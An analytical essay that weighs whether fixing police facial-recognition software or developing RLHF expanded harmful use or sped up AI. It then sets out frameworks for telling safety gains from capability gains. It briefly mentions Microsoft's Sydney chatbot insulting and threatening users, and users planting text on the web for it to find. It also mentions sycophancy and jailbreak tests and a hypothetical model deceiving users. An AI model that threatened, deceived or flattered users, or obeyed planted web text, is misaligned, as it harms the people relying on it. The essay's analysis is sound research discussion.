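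An injunction would be a real limit on police power. The rule about wanted people may not be, since officers could believe there are wanted people in almost any busy town centre. How much the law restrains anyone will depend on details that are mostly missing. On 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says the bill would apply in England and Wales. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) describes a June letter from digital-rights groups that listed the minimum protections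 they thought the bill should contain.

One stated purpose of the law is to expand police use of facial recognition. The Home Office said the existing patchwork of rules did not give police the confidence to use it "at significantly greater scale". This is the clearest British evidence that correcting a flaw can enable wider use, though the flaw here is in the law rather than the software. A statute can restrict some uses and still increase use overall, because chief constables who were afraid of being sued now know what is allowed.

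### Whether errors held police back

In the database case, police kept searching even though they knew about the bias. They rejected the setting that would have reduced it because that setting also reduced their leads. A stricter threshold, rather than the errors, limited their use of the system for a month. So one argument for leaving police software unrepaired, that its faults will keep police from relying on it, fails in the case where it was most likely to hold.

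Essex is some evidence the other way. The force stopped using its facial recognition cameras for about seven months after its own tests found a possible bias. Perhaps Essex could do without a few vans more easily than every force in the country could do without leads in ordinary investigations. Essex had also faced public criticism over its equality assessment, while the database's faults were still secret. But the pause affected only one force, and it ended with a software update and a new policy. As critics of repair would predict, an error stopped the cameras and a correction helped to start them again.

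The national expansion is harder to attribute to better software. The Home Office was working to increase searches in winter 2023, before it had the test results. The big rise in searches happened with the biased algorithm, and the government ordered more vans long before the replacement was ready. The vans also use different software, so correcting the database didn't make them more accurate. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, has also described an ambition that doesn't depend on the error rate. She said that her vision in her previous post, at the justice ministry, was a system in which "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was talking about criminal justice, not about everybody in the street.

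Correcting the software may still have helped expand its use. The November announcement mentions the new algorithm's lack of bias and the testing of the vans' software alongside the plans for wider use, presumably because ministers think this will reassure people. The 2021 upgrade is more likely than the Idemia purchase to have increased use, since searches rose steeply after the upgrade, and seven times as many correct matches would give detectives a good reason to search more often. But pressure from the Home Office and the inspectorate, and a growing stock of security footage, would also have increased searches.

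Telling these causes apart would require a similar police service that had kept its flawed software, and there isn't one. Scotland is only a partial contrast. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reports that just 2% of Police Scotland's retrospective searches produced a potential match, yet its police kept searching. Scottish politicians objected that scanning the public with live cameras would depart radically from policing by consent, a concern that a better algorithm would not resolve.

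Replacing the database software will provide a better test in 2027. If searches grow no faster than they did under the old algorithm, and police chiefs keep the settings the laboratory found fair, the repair will have reduced errors without greatly expanding use. If searches jump, or the chiefs loosen the threshold again to get more leads, the critics will have a much stronger case.

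## How much human-feedback training sped up AI

There is no second AI industry that did without RLHF, just as Britain has no second police service that kept its flawed software. Any figure for how much RLHF sped up AI is therefore an estimate of the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The estimates range from a few days to about four months, partly because people have estimated different things. Since 2024, a newer kind of reinforcement learning has also raised a question that the original estimates left out.

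### From Atari to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. People compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour, and judged less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it a fairly complex new behaviour, which answered the objection that human judgements take too much time.

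A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined such comparisons with demonstrations by human players. The combination beat plain imitation of the players in seven of nine games. Whether imitation could have replaced RLHF in ChatGPT was later a central dispute, but the Atari results are poor evidence on that question. A game score rewards playing better than the demonstrator, whereas a chatbot that only answered as well as a good human writer would already have been a remarkable product in 2022.

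Applying human-feedback training to language models took longer than Christiano expected. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but Geoffrey Irving's team finished one in 2019, after building much of the software needed to train large language models with human feedback. Christiano then took over the team and prepared the method for products.

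The first product was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 and used similar training on a stronger model. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

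### What the raters preferred

The smallest of OpenAI's three InstructGPT models had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Raters still preferred the small model's answers to GPT-3's. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time even when GPT-3 got a prompt designed to make it follow instructions better.

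These percentages measure how often OpenAI's contractors preferred one model's answers to another's on a particular set of prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, so they were largely requests for which people want a model that follows instructions. Most of the raters had also supplied the training data, although a separate group that had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers are. A model whose answers were always slightly better would win every comparison, but customers might not pay extra for it.

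Preference also doesn't measure what a model can do. RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed most of this loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into RLHF. But the improvements weren't limited to politeness. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

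*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains by how many times more computing power a developer would have had to use in pretraining to get the same improvement. For InstructGPT, the figure was more than 3,900 times for following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many others. The extra training used about 0.31% as much computing power as the original training. People can therefore cite InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF sped up AI enormously or hardly at all, depending on which tasks they care about.

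Those figures also include the effect of the supervised training that came before RLHF. A better comparison is with a model that had only the supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the finished InstructGPT to such a model 73% of the time, so RLHF added something beyond what the model gained from imitating the contractors' answers. It is less clear whether customers would have rejected the supervised version.

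### Ten billion dollars

In a 2023 defence of his work, Christiano claimed that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused to read this just after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and that this had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

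Christiano answered that people had changed their minds about AI because ChatGPT was free, easy to find and designed for conversation. GPT-3 had reached the public mainly through tools for developers, and few people had noticed how good it was or how much its successors had improved. He thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that someone would soon have closed the gap between what models could do and what the public thought they could do, probably when GPT-4 came out.

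He also thought Habryka was giving one cause too much credit. GPT-3, OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and better chips had also affected investment, and he complained that if each cause were credited with an effect that large, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation to be explained.

Habryka defended his figure with rough numbers. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 2–5% of that. He guessed that investment varied by about 50% between years and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That half would be $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of it.

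Christiano then said he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and was probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. He also corrected the mathematics in Habryka's favour. When independent causes combine, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varied by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have had a typical effect of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Christiano's complaint that the attributions added up to too much was therefore weaker than it had seemed.

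Another reader thought the assumed total was too high, because large companies couldn't hire people fast enough to spend so much. He guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7% of that. A smaller total makes ChatGPT's share larger, so this objection strengthens Habryka's argument if the $10 billion is right.

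#### From dollars to weeks

Extra investment matters to this argument only if it brings dangerous systems sooner. Very roughly, if 2% more investment for a year produces 2% more progress that year, the gain is about one week. A 5% increase would gain about two and a half weeks. Christiano estimated the gain at one to two weeks, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

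Habryka thought each dollar of this money sped up AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it went to companies trying to build general intelligence. Multiplying the crude estimate of one to two and a half weeks by three to five gives 3 to 13 weeks. He also allowed for some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks.

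| Estimate | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably accepts 2–5% of the total |
| Time lost because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small |
| Time lost because of Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | No figure | A few days |

The weeks in the table are estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI, not how much RLHF did. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, it sped up AI by 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano didn't say what percentage was due to RLHF, but if it were 10%, his 1 to 4 weeks would become about one to three days.

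He estimated the effect of his own work, covering both RLHF and his part in OpenAI's early language-model training, in a footnote he added long after the original post. He wildly guessed, in his words, that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI but not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years. Three tenths of a per cent of four years is a little over four days, so the two parts of his guess agree. He added that it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant, since it is a large effect for one person.

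### Why the estimates differ

Christiano and Habryka disagree most about how replaceable the work on RLHF was. Christiano never thought RLHF would go undiscovered, and he expected companies to build it once it mattered commercially. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano was confident that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway.

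Habryka didn't think Schulman was a fair test, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have refused if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted an example of a company that had built RLHF without any connection to Christiano's circle. The only other laboratory he knew of was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He also pointed out that nobody else took the opportunity between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said that gap was a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

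By 2021, two other groups had separately fine-tuned models on large public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions, without any reinforcement learning. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on their data, the resulting models did slightly worse than OpenAI's own supervised baseline, because the public tasks didn't resemble what customers asked for. So rivals already knew that models could learn to follow instructions, but they lacked data on what paying customers wanted, which any company with customers could collect. This supports Christiano's view that someone would have produced a usable assistant anyway, though it doesn't show much about when they would have done so.

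Replaceability also changes how to count the $10 billion. Christiano proposed asking how much money was moved forward in time, and by how long. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Suppose GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement without ChatGPT, and that the excitement raised investment by 2–5%. Then ChatGPT added three and a half months of extra spending, worth about two to five days of progress by the crude conversion above. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is higher, so he presumably expected a longer delay or other effects, such as more people entering the field.

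This argument also limits the safety benefits that defenders of RLHF can claim for it. Habryka recalled that some of the people who now called the method replaceable had once justified working on it by saying that it might otherwise not happen. Christiano answers that doing it early let researchers start on harder problems sooner. That is consistent with calling the method replaceable, but it means that if RLHF would have arrived six months later anyway, the early work only brought its safety benefits forward by six months.

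Much of the AI investment in 2023 had little to do with building more powerful models. The total includes both a bank's purchase of a chatbot and a laboratory's spending on training a larger model. Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about his multiplier. Without it, his range would fall most of the way to Christiano's, so much of their apparent disagreement about RLHF is about where investors' money went.

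His last reason is harder to express in weeks. He worried most about the competitors that ChatGPT had drawn in, because he thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading laboratories of the time. If he is right, ChatGPT could have increased the danger even if powerful AI arrives on the same date. But this objection is to OpenAI's decision to release a free chatbot, and OpenAI could have released one using supervised training alone.

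### Text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and Sydney

Comparing two of OpenAI's commercial models comes close to isolating the effect of RLHF. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised training on answers that people had written or rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that average scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a model behaves when hostile users try to make it misbehave. Another commenter guessed that RLHF helps models only a little in giving good answers but more in avoiding terrible ones. That would matter commercially, since a company worried about its reputation may judge a chatbot by its worst answers.

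It also matters how people reached a model. The table sets out the comparison that would answer Habryka's question.

| How people used it | Supervised training only | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for developers | text-davinci-002: no public sensation | text-davinci-003: no public sensation |
| Chatbot for the public | Perhaps Microsoft's Sydney | ChatGPT: 100 million users in two months |

The top row supports Christiano, because capable models that followed instructions had been on sale without causing much excitement. But the evidence from text-davinci-003 is weak, since OpenAI released it only two days before ChatGPT. Nobody had released a good supervised chatbot that anyone could use before the public saw ChatGPT, so the argument lacks the evidence it needs.

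In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which became known by its internal name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal, because the best available substitute had produced an "economically unviable" product.

This comparison has several problems as an experiment. People could only guess how Microsoft trained Sydney. Sydney tended to repeat itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither had RLHF, which suggests Microsoft trained Sydney badly. Sydney could also search the web, and users deliberately planted text there for it to find. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at the time.

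"Unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft shortened the conversations and kept the product running. But a company with less money, or without a search engine to attach the chatbot to, might have withdrawn it. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would remain far worse than ChatGPT's. The bet was sensible because it would have tested whether poor data or a poor method caused the failures.

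This evidence suggests that RLHF made chatbots noticeably better and safer to release, but that a company with good supervised data could have launched a popular one without it. In the years up to ChatGPT, RLHF therefore more plausibly sped up AI by days or a few weeks than by the months Habryka suggests. Christiano would put the figure even lower, because he expects the overhang to cancel most of any delay.

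### Reinforcement learning becomes a source of capability

In 2023 Christiano said that RLHF didn't seem to increase the abilities most relevant to danger. Reinforcement learning began to increase them the following year. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering, and reward them when the final answer passes a check.

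Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, it should appear first in these subjects.

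More direct evidence came in late 2026, when the companies published their pretraining losses. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better, and later training doesn't affect it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. The figures below are from a Chinese press report on his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

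| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured their losses on different text, so the numbers are comparable only within each company. GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. That gain took 11 months, whereas at the old pace of 6 points a year it would have taken more than three and a half years. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

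Reasoning models write far more before they answer, which makes each use cost more. Part of the 22-point gain comes from this extra writing rather than from what reinforcement learning taught the model, although a model has to learn to use the extra length well.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that methods other than pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. His article was the first to publish the pretraining losses from which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. Both claims can be true, because later training can account for nearly all the progress in a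 period when pretraining hardly improved, even if it only brings out what pretraining put there.

That period seems to be over. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The measurements come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and the company admits the sample is small. Still, they are a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning has driven progress in 2026 as it did in 2025.

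#### What the totals include

Kaplan says recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

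Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods have improved. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, *C*, and related it to the computing power used in training, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much extra computing power helps, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. From families of models in which only the size changed, they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

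e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The three model families used, all versions of Meta's Llama, gave very different values of *k*, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. A larger problem here is that *b* includes every improvement in method, such as better pretraining data, RLHF and reasoning training, so the factor of six doesn't show how much RLHF contributed.

Comparing estimates that include and exclude training after pretraining doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback either. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes this later training and estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year, whereas an earlier study of pretraining found about 3. But the higher estimate measures how quickly models trained with less computing power catch up with a level others have already reached. One reader objected that much of it comes from a few inefficient models,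 such as Grok 3, that were easy to improve on.

The timing is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. When they tested their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average. So the date could be wrong, or something besides reasoning training could have started the acceleration.

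In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests testing the cause of the speedup by comparing companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, that would be better evidence that this training was the cause than a single trend for the whole industry. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, already scored 7.6 points more than its predecessor with the same pretraining loss, so Anthropic was getting some benefit from the training well before its models began to improve faster.

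### Whether reasoning models descend from RLHF

If reasoning models exist because of RLHF, the 2023 estimates left out its largest effect. That effect would be a major capabilities externality, meaning a side effect of safety research that increases general capabilities.

Human-feedback training and the training of reasoning models both reward a language model for answers that score well. Irving's team had to build software to train language models this way, and InstructGPT showed that the method worked on a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had years of practice with it by the time it released the first reasoning models in 2024.

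But the new training drops the human raters and reward model that made RLHF distinctive, because a mathematics problem with a known answer needs neither. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a general algorithm that Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017, and researchers had long used reinforcement learning in games, where the score is also automatic. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey already included a method that needed no human preferences, in which models wrote programming puzzles, a computer checked their solutions, and developers trained the models on the correct ones.

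In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The model became much better at mathematics without any human-feedback stage, so reasoning training doesn't technically require RLHF. The development of reasoning training may still have depended on RLHF, because DeepSeek was following OpenAI.

How much RLHF sped up AI by leading to reasoning training therefore also depends on how much sooner reasoning training arrived. Suppose capability rises by 6 points a year before reasoning training and by 14 points a year afterwards, as in Epoch's figures. Each month by which RLHF brought reasoning training forward would then put models about 0.67 points ahead at every later date, which is about two and a half weeks of progress at the new pace. If RLHF brought it forward by four months, models would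 be about ten weeks ahead, which is within the range Habryka gave for ChatGPT, though he used a different method. If RLHF brought it forward by only two weeks, they would be about eight days ahead.

An estimate of four months seems high, because many researchers knew about both reinforcement learning and automatic checking. But even a short head start in this area would be longer than the few days Christiano assigned to his own work, so someone could accept his reasoning about ChatGPT and still think his total is too low.

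### Data that would settle the matter

The historical record lacks the comparison needed to settle the commercial dispute. A company could take one pretrained model, give half its users a version with good supervised training and the other half a version with RLHF, and keep the interface the same. It would then count how many users of each version came back, how many paid, and how often hostile users got it to produce something scandalous. A test today would be imperfect because users now expect more of a chatbot. Results from OpenAI's internal trials in 2022 would be better evidence, if the company kept them.

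Dated documents from other companies would help show whether they would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano's case would be much stronger if Google or Meta had a serious RLHF project before InstructGPT came out, while Habryka's would be more convincing if their projects began only after ChatGPT. Budget drafts from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 could also show how much spending it added, and how much of that went to training larger models.

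Reasoning models would be the easiest part to investigate, because companies can still run the experiment. They could give the same pretrained model reasoning training with and without an earlier RLHF stage, and publish its capability after each step. The figures from Pachocki and Kaplan cover only the loss after pretraining and the capability of the finished model. Between those two points, companies train the model on supervised examples, human preferences and automatically checked answers, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

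## How to tell which improvements reduce danger

A researcher deciding whether to publish a new training method has to guess whether it will lower the total danger or add to it. She can't wait for companies to run the experiments that would show how much RLHF sped up AI. A city council deciding whether to pay for a bias audit has the same problem. AI safety researchers, police abolitionists and economists have each worked out ways to tell useful improvements from harmful ones, but they often disagree about which are useful.

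### Weighing safety against capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, compare two new models that improve on an existing one. The first does better on a safety test but is otherwise no more capable. The second does better on the safety test and on everything else. They consider the first a clear improvement. They are unsure about the second because greater intelligence can help a model avoid accidents but can also make it more destructive if someone misuses it or loses control of it. The second model's extra ability is called a capabilities externality.

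They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves a particular safety goal, such as resistance to attack. They also ask how much it improves something that tends to go with general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs) or the score in an Atari game. A method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capabilities, and more cautious researchers can insist on almost no gain in capabilities.

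The aim is to make models safer than they would have become anyway. One ability that makes models safer is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those the model trained on. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this, so improving anomaly detection only by building a more accurate classifier adds nothing that ordinary progress wouldn't have brought. Other methods improve it without changing accuracy much.

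Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and an honest one asserts only what it believes. Accuracy is a general capability, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty. If a model's chemistry answers get no more accurate but it starts to flag the uncertain ones, people can rely on it more safely. It becomes only slightly more useful to a poisoner, who also benefits from knowing which answers to trust.

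They are wary of RLHF when raters judge how well a model summarises, answers questions or writes code, because users prefer smarter models. They would prefer that researchers teach models about lasting human goods such as knowledge and friendship. But RLHF doesn't clearly fail their test. It made InstructGPT much better at following instructions and slightly worse at some reading tests, so a researcher could make RLHF pass or fail by choosing which ability to measure.

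The test also applies to facial recognition if safety means a smaller error gap between groups and capability means finding the right person. Retraining on more varied photographs narrows the gap by recognising more people correctly, so it improves both. A stricter threshold improves only safety. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Britain's database software, a slightly stricter threshold removed most of the false matches for Black women and lost only a few correct ones. The test therefore ranks the threshold above the retraining, as many abolitionists would.

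### Safety tests that measure ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether the field's safety tests measure anything separate from capability. Hendrycks is a co-author, so the study extends his earlier argument and isn't an independent check on it.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, because models good at one test were usually good at the others. They used each model's value on this combination as its capabilities score.

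Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means no consistent relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar correlation is hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

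| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
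| RMS calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its restrictions | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests were closely tied to capabilities. A company can raise its scores on those tests just by training a larger model, then advertise the results as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Part of it asks questions whose answers are clear from the text, which its designers included only as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on that part have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety result.

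The advice to work on calibration survives, but only with the right formula. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. It combines two quantities:

Brier score = calibration error² + average of *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is right 95% of the time and always claims to be certain. It is overconfident, yet its score is 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05, which looks much better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, so it mostly rewarded knowing more. The calibration error on its own had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren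 and colleagues also found that this error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in models without chat training, so making models pleasanter to talk to seems to have made their confidence less reliable.

A correlation across models doesn't show what any particular method does. Larger models score higher on TruthfulQA, but someone might raise a model's score without making it better at anything else. On the biosecurity test the correlation is negative, meaning the weakest models look safest, so a company could improve its result by making a model worse at biology in general. The study's models, such as Llama 3, are much weaker than those of 2026, and Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the tests whenever training methods change.

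#### When a gain in both is still worth having

A method that raises capabilities can still lower the total danger. If a new kind of training halved how often a model deceived its users and made the model slightly better at everything, refusing to use that training would leave users deceived twice as often. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can leave capabilities work to the many people already doing it and study problems that few people are studying. They don't treat capabilities as bad in themselves.

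This is good advice for someone choosing among several projects. But if thousands of people are advancing capabilities anyway, one researcher's contribution to that will hardly change when dangerous systems arrive, while the reduction in deception might not have happened without her. Her contribution to capabilities matters more when the whole industry will adopt the method, as it did RLHF. The test is therefore most useful for catching work whose only safety benefit would have come from larger models anyway. It gives a weaker reason to reject a method that improves safety in ways that larger models won't.

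### Money, tools and reach

Abolitionists look at what a change does for the institution that owns the technology. Critical Resistance asks four questions about any police reform:

- Does it reduce funding to the police?
- Does it challenge the idea that police make people safer?
- Does it reduce the tools, tactics and technology that police have?
- Does it reduce the scale of policing?

More training for officers fails all four because it costs money, teaches new tactics, widens the range of problems that police handle, and implies that violence comes from a lack of training. Shrinking the force passes all four. The group also lists civilian oversight boards among reformist reforms, because they make policing look legitimate and because some boards come to depend on the institution they oversee. It grants that a board with real power could take tools away from the police, but says none has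 ever existed, despite more than 50 years of campaigning.

Abolitionist Futures has adapted the questions for Britain and also applied them to new surveillance technologies, which fail every question. It objects that these technologies help police refine their targeting and give an impression of objectivity while entrenching discrimination. It supports steps such as scrapping the Gangs Matrix, a police database, and putting firewalls between the police and the data that essential services hold.

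Neither group's chart covers the facial recognition measures below, but the same questions give fairly clear answers.

| Measure | Less funding? | Challenges the idea that police make people safer? | Fewer tools? | Smaller scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | No, audits cost money | No, and a good result reassures people | Only if a bad result ends a contract | No |
| Stricter threshold | No | No | No, but the tool finds less | Slightly, with fewer leads |
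| Deleting a photo database | Yes, a little | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Requiring a warrant for each search | No, it adds work | No | Partly | Yes, if it deters routine searches |

Deletion does best on the four questions, and it should appeal to reformists too. Deleting a third of a database should remove about a third of its false matches, as long as these are rare. It would also remove people whom police never charged from all future searches. Some of those people would be real offenders, whom police could then no longer find by searching the database, and the four questions leave out that drawback.

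People who want to abolish facial recognition disagree about whether police should need a warrant to use it. British police would surely run fewer database searches if a judge had to approve each one. But the judge's approval would make the remaining searches look more legitimate, which is also the complaint about oversight boards.

The questions also take more judgment to apply than they seem to. Abolitionist Futures counts a British scheme for improving stop and search as a reformist reform, even though it acknowledges that the scheme reduced the number of stops. It objects that people of colour made up a larger share of those stopped afterwards. That is a serious complaint about fairness, but fewer stops means a smaller scale of policing in the ordinary sense. *Reforming Abolition* argues that the line between reform and abolition is blurry and that this may even be beneficial, because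 most abolitionists want to reform something and mainly disagree about what.

A larger gap is that none of the questions is about whether fewer innocent people go to jail. Software that refused to search with a dark, blurred picture might have kept Robert Dillon out of jail, yet it would fail almost all of the questions. They are a good way to find out whether a change makes an institution stronger, but not whether it reduces harm.

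When Critical Resistance's test for police reforms is applied to an AI company, RLHF fails and a legal cap on model size passes. Better calibration also fails, because customers will pay for a model that indicates accurately how likely its answers are to be right. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend better calibration, but they measure what changes in the model, whereas Critical Resistance looks at what changes for its owner. Outside evaluators who work inside a company resemble a police oversight board. They might stop a dangerous release, or they might come to depend on the company and improve its reputation.

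### Safety work on systems already in use

A company may respond to safety work by releasing a riskier system. This effect, known as risk compensation, is a reason to prefer safety work on systems that people will use anyway over work that makes a more dangerous system fit to release.

Suppose a company's public model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a stronger, unreleased model has a 10% chance. The company will replace the public model with the stronger one once the stronger one's risk falls below 5%. Research that halves the public model's risk lowers the danger from 1% to 0.5%. But if research instead cuts the stronger model's risk to 4%, the company will release it, and the danger will rise from 1% to 4%.

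But if the company was going to release the stronger model regardless, the same research lowers the danger from 10% to 4%, far more than work on the old model could. So the advice depends on whether fear of a disaster is actually keeping the company from releasing it. A legal bar on releasing the stronger model would remove the dilemma, because researchers could study it for as long as they liked without their first success leading to its release.

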